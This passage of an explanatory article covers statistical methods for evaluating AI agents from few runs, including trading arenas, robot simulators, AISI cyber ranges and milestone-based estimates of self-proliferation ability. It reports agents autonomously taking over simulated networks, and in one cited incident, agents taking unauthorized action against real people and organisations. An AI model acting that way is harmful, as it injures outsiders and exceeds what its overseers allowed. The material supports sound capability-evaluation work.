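| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

An S of 1 sustained over many years would be excellent for a professional fund. Alpha Arena's first season lasted about 17 days, or 0.047 years. Over that period, a model would have needed an S of about 9 for its true excess return to equal 1.96 standard errors, and about 13 for 80% power. So even if Qwen3 Max was a good trader, the season was too short to establish it.

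Recording the balance every minute instead of every day doesn't shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. Dividing a year into k periods divides the average return per period by k but its standard deviation only by √k. If the ratio of average return to standard deviation is S for a year, it is therefore S/√k for each period. The evaluator then needs k times as many periods, which take the same total time.

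More independent bets help. If each bet has a ratio of 0.05, an agent that makes 400 a year has an S of 0.05 × √400 = 1, and one that makes 10,000 has an S of 5 and needs only about four months for 80% power. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so holding six of them is closer to making one independent bet than six.

### Replaying the business

A simulator can give every model the same luck, as in duplicate poker. In Vending-Bench, sales depend on prices, the weather, the day of the week, the season and random noise. An evaluator could use the same random draws for every model, along with the same dates for supplier closures and late deliveries. Each source of luck needs its own list of random numbers, indexed by date or supplier. If the simulator drew from a single list in order, one extra purchase by an agent would change every later draw.

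Supplier emails are harder to keep the same across agents. In the first version, a language model wrote the replies in response to what the agent asked. Two agents that negotiate differently get different replies, and from then on they no longer face the same luck. The evaluator could still fix each supplier's lowest price and honesty in advance.

Running two models under the same simulated conditions multiplies the number of runs needed to compare them by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their balances under those conditions. ρ may well be small here, because daily fluctuations in demand largely average out over a year, and the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe usually began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. Two models don't share that kind of luck, even under the same conditions, because it arises inside each agent. An evaluator should measure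 ρ by running a few cheap models through the same simulated years before relying on this design.

Another option is to get more than one number from each run. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and lists evaluations that also measure progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) shows how the operating histories of real cafes and shops can become repeatable tests. An evaluator could start many short episodes from such records, for example on the morning when a delivery is late. These episodes would give a far more precise estimate of how often an agent mishandles that situation than five full-year runs would, but they wouldn't show whether the agent stays coherent for a whole year.

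### Correcting for the market

A live market already gives all models the same prices, but this helps a comparison only if they take similar positions. Protos reported that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the other models, while Claude rarely did. If one model bets on a rise and another on a fall, their results are negatively correlated, and the difference between them is noisier than if they had traded in separate periods. With a correlation of −0.5, the comparison needs 1.5 times as much data.

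Subtracting each portfolio's market exposure removes this problem. Let m be the return of the whole market and β the portfolio's typical exposure to it, so that β = 2 means that the portfolio tends to move twice as much as the market. The corrected return is

corrected return = r − βm

If the market falls by 10% and a portfolio with β = 2 loses 25%, market exposure explains 20 points of the loss and the trader's other decisions account for the remaining 5. As with a control variate, how much this adjustment reduces variance depends on the correlation between the portfolio and the market. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance.

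Nobody knows the market's true average return, whereas the average value of a card in poker follows from the rules. The evaluator therefore subtracts all of βm, not just its deviation from a known average. This measures the return beyond what the exposure alone would have earned, not the expected profit.

A more detailed correction could also remove the skill. Before fees, a trader's profit is the sum of each position multiplied by the price change that followed. Treating every price change as luck, as AIVAT treats every card, would subtract the entire profit and give all traders a score of zero. Correcting only for the portfolio's typical exposure keeps the gains from choosing particular coins and changing positions at the right time.

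Even a well-corrected season covers only one stretch of the market. A strategy that follows trends may do well in a fortnight of steady falls and badly in one with sudden reversals. These differences between seasons act like task noise, which running more copies of a model at the same time doesn't reduce. Suppose a model's expected return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seasons, and the returns of its copies have a standard deviation of 20 points within a season. Ten copies in one season then give a standard error of √(10² + 20²/10) = 11.8 points. One copy in each of ten seasons gives √((10² + 20²)/10) = 7.1 points with the same number of accounts, but takes ten times as long. Replaying old prices would be quicker, but the model's training data may include them, so only periods after its training ended are safe to use.

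## Robots tested with help from a simulator

Robot researchers also have few episodes to work with, because someone has to set up each physical trial and put the objects back afterwards. Evaluators can usually run only about 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). Simulated trials take much less work, but simulators reproduce friction, lighting and contact between objects imperfectly, so a simulated success rate can be far from the real one. Researchers can still use the simulated results as a control variate and correct the simulator's errors with a few real trials.

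### Correcting a simulator with 30 real trials

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for studies with few real measurements and many machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and proteomics. For a robot, it works like this:

1. Run the robot in n randomly chosen real conditions, and simulate the same n conditions.
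2. Subtract each simulated outcome f from the real outcome Y, and average these gaps.
3. Simulate N further conditions of the same kind, average the outcomes, and add the average gap.

If the simulator is 10 percentage points too optimistic, the average gap will be about −10 points and cancel the error. The two averages come from separate conditions, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

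More simulations shrink the first term. The second depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 18 of 30 real trials (60%). In the simulator, it succeeds in 21 of the same 30 conditions (70%) and in 720 of 1,000 further ones (72%). The estimate of its real success rate is 72% + (60% − 70%) = 62%. Suppose the real and simulated outcomes match in 23 of the 30 trials. In 2 trials the real robot succeeds and the simulated one fails, and in 5 the reverse happens. The gap Y − f between the real and simulated outcomes is then 1 in 2 trials, −1 in 5 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 7/30 − 0.1² = 0.223. The variance of the real outcomes alone is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

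variance without the simulator = 0.24/30 = 0.0080

variance with the simulator = 0.202/1,000 + 0.223/30 = 0.0076

A thousand simulations have reduced the number of real trials needed by about one, because subtracting the full simulated outcome, f, from the real outcome adds nearly as much noise as it removes. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance, subtracting f in full helps only when their correlation is above 0.5.

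The remedy is to multiply every simulated outcome by a weight λ. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a well-chosen λ its variance is never higher than that of the real measurements alone. A weight of zero ignores the simulator altogether. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the variance that remains:

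best λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f)

variance = [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)] × Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes of the same trial. In the example, ρ is 0.50 and the best weight is 0.52. The variance falls to 0.0060, a quarter less than without the simulator. If the simulator had been wrong about only 3 trials, all of them real failures, ρ would have been 0.80, and the 30 real trials would have been as informative as 80.

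The table shows the share of real trials that the best weight saves when the evaluator runs 30 of them.

| Correlation | 30 extra simulations | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 45% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 74% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 89% | 97% |

As with any control variate, simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulations reduce the trials by only a quarter.

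An evaluator with 30 pairs can't tell in advance which row applies. A measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.17 to 0.73, which means a saving from about 3% to 53%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two such correlations apart.

### What simulators have saved

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the unweighted method, which they called SureSim, to a robot arm. They tested two policies, the programs that control a robot. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose model that they had trained further to put seven objects into a box. The arm scored 1 for completing the task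 and could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They repeatedly sampled 60 real results along with the matching simulated results, and added simulations of up to 2,100 other objects.

| Policy | Extra simulated results | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the gap | Real trials saved |
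|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, each real result is an average over five starting positions, so the 60 results took 300 physical runs.

The variances suggest that savings of up to 48% and 35% were possible in the first two rows. SureSim probably saved less because its intervals have an exact guarantee at any sample size, so, like the exact intervals for poker, they must allow for extreme scores that haven't occurred yet. In the third row, π0 scored 0.98 on average, and the simulator could not predict its rare failures. Subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. Giving them a weight close to zero would have prevented this.

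To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues had already given the real and simulated policies the same random seed and simulated 20 slightly different starting positions for every real one. Averaging the 20 simulated results reduces luck in the simulator but not in the real trial.

Luo and colleagues also gained little from simulation when they tested how closely a four-legged robot followed commanded speeds. They ran 200 real tests and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but only 150 pairs were left for the estimate, so its variance was only 6% lower than at the start. They equate a gain of this size with running 38% more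 real tests, although about 6% more would be enough to lower the variance by 6%.

Their successor method, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need simulations that match the real trials. It trains a neural network to predict real results from whatever related data exist, such as tests of earlier policies or drives in another region, then corrects the predictions with real trials that the network did not see in training. This cut the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot manipulation.

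In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulators to decide how much weight each real trial gets. As with weighted poker hands, the weighting can bias the average. They prove that the weighted average beats an ordinary one only if the weighting reduces variance by more than the square of the bias.

Reports of very accurate simulators often refer to the correlation between predicted and real average success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a neural network that generates video predicting the results of a robot's actions. For six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. A high correlation between averages makes the network useful for ranking policies. But how many real trials the network can replace depends on whether it also predicts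 which sessions a given policy fails, and that correlation could be much lower.

### Comparing two policies and stopping early

Researchers can also run fewer trials without using a simulator. STEP, a sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, compares the success rates of two policies and can stop after any pair of trials. Checking the data repeatedly raises the false-positive rate, so the evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and an error rate, for example 50 trials per policy and 5%.

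A program then works out, before the first trial, which results would be decisive enough to stop testing. For each number of trials, it calculates how likely every combination of successes would be if the policies were equally good. It marks as many combinations as decisive as it can while keeping the total false-positive rate within a limit. The limit is 0.1% after the first pair of trials, 0.2% after the second, and so on up to 5% after the fiftieth. The probabilities are exact, so the test doesn't rely on the normal curve.

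In one experiment, a robot folded a towel in 56% of 50 trials with a briefly trained policy and in 92% with a policy trained for longer. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each policy, or after 23 if the evaluator had allowed for up to 500 trials. A fixed-length test needs about 23 trials of each for 80% power at these success rates, but the evaluator would have to know the rates in advance to choose that number.

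In two comparisons on placing a carrot on a plate, the observed success rates differed by smaller amounts, 8 and 9 percentage points, and STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting differences of this size requires allowing about 500 trials per policy.

STEP's headline reduction of up to 32% in trials is relative to other sequential tests. It comes from three simulated tasks on which STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, while two existing methods needed 554 and 578.

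A 2026 successor gets more information from each trial by using partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they update it:

new X = X × [1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy)]

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

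The original experimenters ran each of two policies 50 times on each of five physical tasks, for 500 trials in all. STEP would have needed 376 of these trials using only success and failure, while the new test would have needed 286 using partial credit. An older test that also accepts partial credit would have needed slightly fewer, 260, so most of the reduction came from using partial credit. For cutting an apple, the comparison was still unsettled after 50 trials per policy using success and failure, but was settled after 29 using partial credit.

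With partial credit, a policy that usually gets most of the way through a task can have a higher average score than one that finishes more often, so a significant difference in average score does not establish a difference in success rate.

### Cheap predictors for language-model agents

For language-model agents, an automated grader, a smaller model or the results of earlier agents could take the simulator's place, though each would save something different.

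*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses a language model's judgments as a control variate for human ones, and shows that the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the two. The method saves only human grading, because the agent must still produce every piece of work that the model grades. This helps when experts must read long reports, but not with a coding task, where running the agent is the main expense and automated tests grade the work at almost no cost.

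Evaluators can reduce the number of runs they need by using a smaller model or the results of earlier agents to predict which tasks are hard. They run the new agent on a random sample of tasks and correct its score for how hard the sample was. If the agent attempts every task in a fixed benchmark, there is nothing to correct, because the sample is the whole benchmark.

Such a predictor can't predict the new agent's luck on a task. Even if it gave the agent's exact success probability on every task, its squared correlation with the results of single attempts would only equal the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation was about one half in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiment, so a perfect forecast of task difficulty would have saved about half of the runs.

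A single run of a similar model would save less. Wang found that pairing halves the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' attempts at the same task, and so a saving of at most a quarter. Averaging many runs of the cheap model would bring the saving closer to a half, if the same tasks are hard for both models.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports measured savings from using earlier agents in a different way. The method trains two small classifiers on past runs to recognize when an agent is about to succeed or fail, from signs such as repeated edits that leave an error message unchanged. When either classifier is confident enough, the program stops the run and records the predicted outcome. A full pass of SWE-bench Verified with a leading model cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026. On that benchmark, the method stopped about 35% of runs early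 and saved 26% of all steps. Its predictions were 95% accurate, and the agents' scores shifted by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

These predictions replace real outcomes and nothing corrects them, so the shift is a bias that more runs won't remove. The bias could be larger for an agent that works in unusual ways, because the classifiers were trained on data from other agents.

The evaluator could remove the bias by letting a random half of the stopped runs continue to the end and using their results to correct the predictions for the rest. If 9 of 175 predictions are wrong, this correction adds noise of about 0.6 percentage points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance rises by 16%, while the saving in steps shrinks to 13%. For the same number of steps, the evaluation is no more precise than one with complete runs. Early stopping at this accuracy is useful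 for quick checks during development, but has little benefit when the score has to be unbiased.

*PACE* (2026) predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to selected test questions that take little compute, without running the agent at all. With no real episodes, an evaluator cannot correct the prediction for a new model that doesn't follow the usual relationship between those answers and the benchmark score.

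### Conditions that poker meets more easily

In poker, the control variate's average follows from the rules or the symmetry of the game, but a simulator's average has to be estimated from simulations. With n real runs and N additional simulated ones, the error in that estimate limits the reduction in variance to N/(N + n), however accurate the simulator is. Luo and colleagues compared 138 real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same scenes, and added 781 simulated drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, which would reduce the variance by 99% if the simulator's average were known exactly. The actual reduction was 83%. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 drives instead of 138.

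A fixed benchmark is closer to poker in this respect. If earlier agents have attempted all 500 tasks, the evaluator knows exactly their average result on those tasks.

The real trials must also be a fair sample of the conditions simulated. Shuffling the deck guarantees this in poker, but robot researchers have to arrange it, and Luo and colleagues warn that real tests often concentrate on interesting or dangerous situations. Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from a different library than the 120 real ones, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed. In the simulator, π0 averaged 0.820 on the real objects' models and 0.772 on the extra ones. The method's estimate includes this whole difference, so if the 120 objects represent what the robot will handle, the estimate is 4.8 points too low, and running more simulations will not correct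 it.

Evaluators usually estimate the weight λ from the same few pairs that they use for the correction, which can make the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator as reality and another as its imitation, so that they could calculate the true average. As they added simulations, the intervals from Luo and colleagues' method became less reliable. With only 30 pairs, choosing λ from earlier tests is safer.

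A simulator requires less than AIVAT in one respect, because it uses only the final outcome of each trial. Evaluators can therefore use it with agents whose action probabilities are unknown, including most commercial language models.

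## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Tests for dangerous abilities often use as few episodes as tests of robots. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, which an agent must take over without human help. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts arrange machines and their weaknesses into a chain of steps, and the agent starts where an attacker has just gained access to the network. Each model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

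One range, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Neither range has defenders who respond to an attack, and setting off alarms does not count against the agent.

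### Three successes and six successes

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gentic.news reported 2 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. The last column shows exact intervals.

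| Model and range | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, earlier count | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, later count | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

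Fisher's exact test compares two small counts without relying on the normal curve. Suppose the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones. Their 9 successes would then be equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 20 attempts. There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to choose those 9 attempts, and the earlier version gets 3 or fewer successes in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so p = 0.37.

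With ten attempts per model, only a very large gap is significant at the 5% level. If one model never succeeds, the other needs at least 5 successes (p = 0.03), since 4 would give p = 0.09. If one model succeeds 3 times, the other needs at least 9 successes. So even the first version's 3 successes don't establish that it was better at completing the range than Opus 4.6, which had none (p = 0.21).

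Fisher's test is conservative with samples this small. If two models both have a true success rate of 50%, it produces a false positive in only about 1.3% of comparisons. But the difference between 3 and 6 successes wouldn't be significant under a less conservative test either, since the ordinary normal approximation gives p = 0.18. The main problem is that there are too few attempts. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per model would detect the difference only 12% of the time. The sample-size formula gives 42 attempts per model.

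AISI cites the newer version as evidence that later versions of the same model can be notably more capable. The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case somewhat. If the earlier version also had ten attempts there, successes on that range rose from 0 to 3. In a combined test with each range's total held fixed, two equally capable versions would produce a split at least this favorable to the newer one (9 of the 12 successes) 3.4% of the time, or p = 0.07 with both directions counted. The newer version is probably better, but these counts alone don't quite establish it.

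More attempts would not have been very expensive. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 42 attempts would cost about $3,600. However, the extra attempts would still only measure the model's success on one network. Because AISI has few ranges, it treats comparisons on them as weaker evidence than comparisons on its larger set of short tasks.

### Zero Energy

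The results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, were much clearer. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

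A few attempts are enough to establish a difference this large. If Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, the difference from 12 successes in 12 attempts would already be significant. If the models were equally good, the probability that both failures among the 14 attempts were Sol's would be 1/C(14, 2) = 1/91, or 1.1%. When one model always succeeds and another always fails, four attempts each are enough (p = 0.03).

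The same counts don't show which of the two successful models is better. The exact intervals for their success rates are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost are more informative. Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest time in 12 runs, and the fastest time tends to fall as the number of runs increases.

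AISI has hit the same ceiling on its short tasks, where the best models succeed almost every time. It limits each attempt on these tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models fail often enough to be compared but understates what they can do.

A configuration mistake in the Zero Energy test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. Every attempt had this advantage, so more attempts would only have given a more precise success rate for the wrong starting point. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

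AISI acknowledges that Sol's failed attempts might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Repeating the attempts under the same limits wouldn't show whether that is true. Because nobody was defending the network, the success rates don't apply to one that a security team is watching.

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. Thesis9 describes the fault as unrelated. If it was, leaving the run out introduces no bias. Counting the run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%.

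### What counting steps adds

Under pass/fail scoring, an attempt that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed. On The Last Ones, the earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

In this comparison, the average is more informative than the number of successes. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Even if all seven had stopped at the same point, the standard deviation across the ten attempts would be 6.9 steps. If the standard deviation was 8 for Mythos Preview and 5 for Opus 4.6, the lead of 6 steps would be 2.0 standard errors, which is close to significance. Comparing 3 successes with 0 gives p = 0.21.

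Ten attempts at 32 steps each do not give 320 independent results. An agent usually reaches a step only after completing the earlier ones, so a single obstacle can keep it from completing any of the steps that follow. If the 320 steps were independent, the standard error of Mythos Preview's average would be 0.8 steps. It is actually at least 6.9/√10 = 2.2 steps, so the 320 results contain no more information than 46 independent ones would.

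How much the step count helps depends on how often the models finish. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has the same chance of getting stuck at each of the 32 steps. The table gives the number of attempts per model needed for 80% power.

| Completion rates to tell apart | Average steps | Attempts, counting only completions | Attempts, using average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 6.4 and 9.7 | 285 | 91 |
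| 10% and 30% | 12.1 and 18.3 | 62 | 50 |
| 30% and 60% | 18.3 and 24.9 | 42 | 45 |

Scoring by steps completed instead of pass or fail cuts the number of attempts needed by two-thirds for models that almost never finish, but doesn't reduce it for models that finish about half the time. Real ranges are less uniform. If most failures happen at one hard step, the average score mainly reflects how often the agent gets past that step, so it is again close to a pass-or-fail measure.

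The average can also hide whether an agent ever completes the attack, which matters most for safety. An agent that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that finishes half its attempts and fails immediately in the rest, but only the second can take over the network. A report should therefore list the final step of every attempt alongside the average.

A low step count doesn't show what the agent lacks. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a result can't show whether the agent lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The count also doesn't measure skill at steps the agent never reached. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its skill with industrial equipment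 remained untested. An evaluator could test that skill by starting agents partway through the range.

The step an agent has reached could serve as a value function, because it indicates how likely the agent is to finish. But a correction like AIVAT also needs known probabilities, such as those of drawing cards from a deck, and a cyber range doesn't provide them. Most of the luck comes from what the agent decides to try, so the evaluator would have to estimate the probability of each choice by rerunning the agent from the same point.

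### Why the shaded bands are not confidence intervals

AISI's charts of The Last Ones plot the average number of steps against the tokens used. The shaded band around each line runs from the worst attempt to the best, and can be mistaken for a confidence interval. More attempts narrow a confidence interval, but they can only widen this band or leave it unchanged, as with the gap between the best and worst coding runs.

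The table shows typical widths, in standard deviations of a single run, when scores follow the normal curve. Scores capped at 32 steps don't follow it closely, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Runs | Band from worst to best | 95% confidence interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With ten runs, the band is about twice as wide as the confidence interval, so two models can differ significantly even when their bands overlap. With three runs, the band is only a third as wide as the confidence interval and makes the average look much more certain than it is. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with eight simulated company networks, shades the range of three runs this way.

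Bands are even harder to compare when the number of runs changes along a line. In AISI's chart, three of the models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but 5 beyond that. Their bands would typically become a third narrower at that point even if the models' results varied as much as before. AISI marks the point with a dashed line and gives the number of runs in the caption.

AISI uses proper intervals for its short tasks. It resamples the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, recalculates the result each time and shades the central 95%. A chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, also has 95% confidence intervals. The same resampling would work for runs on a single range, though with ten runs the interval would tend to be somewhat too narrow.

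### Whether a model can, and how often

Safety thresholds often depend on whether a model can do something at all. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise describes the aim of Zero Energy as testing whether models can find and use a way through the network.

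One genuine success answers such a question, so the other 11 by GPT-6.2 Astra add little. Whether the success was fair matters much more. Because of the configuration mistake, even 12 successes in 12 attempts don't establish that the model can break in from outside. The choice of target matters too. Constantin reports that AISI believes its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, so both findings can be correct, and more attempts on either set wouldn't settle how a threshold should define "hardened".

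Ten failures are far less conclusive than one success. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organisations on the internet. A random sample of ten runs from the 122 would have had a 41% chance of including none of those incidents.

How often a model succeeds matters when an attacker gets only a few chances. If the attacker can retry freely, as on a network without defenders, an interval of 7% to 65% for the success rate means that a 90% chance of at least one success takes between 3 and 34 attempts. At $85 each, those attempts cost between $255 and $2,890. A serious criminal group could afford either amount, so the uncertainty about the rate hardly matters. But if a security team would detect the first failed attempt and lock the attacker out,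 the difference between 7% and 65% matters a great deal, because the attacker can't make up for a low success rate by retrying.

Ten attempts are rarely enough to show whether a model's success rate is above or below a threshold. Suppose a developer must add protections once a model succeeds in more than half of its attempts. At one-sided 95% confidence, showing that the true rate is above 50% requires at least 9 successes in 10, and showing that it is below 50% requires no more than 1. Any result from 2 to 8 is inconclusive, including both of Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones. Measuring a success rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 attempts, or roughly $7,000 at the same price. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, so running a finished range more often may be one of the cheaper ways to improve the evidence.

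## Estimating a success rate too low to observe

Running a finished range more often helps if the agent sometimes succeeds. But an agent that succeeds on average once in 3,000 attempts will probably fail all of 1,000 runs, and the evaluator would learn only that its success rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate that low still matters if attempts are cheap to repeat or many copies of the agent are running.

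### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 1.0 models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. As Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe the method, the evaluators split each task into milestones, intermediate goals that the agent has to reach in order. At each milestone they started the agent from a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier steps, and ran it a few times. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product

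P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ after M₁) × … × P(Mₖ after Mₖ₋₁)

An agent that passes each of four milestones 10% of the time completes the task about once in 10,000 episodes. Running 400 full episodes would probably produce no completions, but testing each milestone separately 100 times would produce about ten successes per milestone.

The gain in precision follows from the variances. With n runs at a milestone whose success rate is p, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is (1 − p)/(np). If all k milestones have the same p and their estimates are independent, the product has

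relative variance = [1 + (1 − p)/(np)]ᵏ − 1

In the example this is 1.09⁴ − 1 = 0.41, so the estimate is typically off by √0.41, or 64% of the true rate. Full episodes have a relative variance of 9,999/n, so the same precision would take about 24,000 of them. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that n runs per milestone never give a higher variance than n full episodes. (Their proof leaves out some small terms, but the result also holds with them.)

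On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound on the success rate, starting from the assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures, the relative probability of a rate p is (1 − p)¹⁰, which favours low rates but doesn't rule out 25%. Combining the distributions for the four milestones gave at least a 97.5% probability that the success rate for the whole task was below 1 in 2,700.

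To get a similar bound from full episodes, an evaluator would need n failures in a row, where

(1 − 1/2,700)ⁿ = 0.025, so n ≈ 9,960

So forty short runs seem to replace almost 10,000 full episodes. All of the saving comes from multiplying the four rates. Ten failures in ten runs at a single milestone are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

### Converting an expert's help into a probability

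If an agent can't pass the milestones, Phuong and colleagues turn to a second method, expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, it proposes N possible actions. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that action is in position i, the step counts as having a probability of

1/(i(i + 1))

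If the expert picks the option in position i, the estimated probability for that step is 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These values add up to 1 over all positions, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The estimate for the task is the product over all steps. If the expert picks positions 1, 3 and 2, it is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144. Phuong and colleagues express the expert's help as information, log₂(i(i + 1)) bits per step, which totals 7.2 bits in this example.

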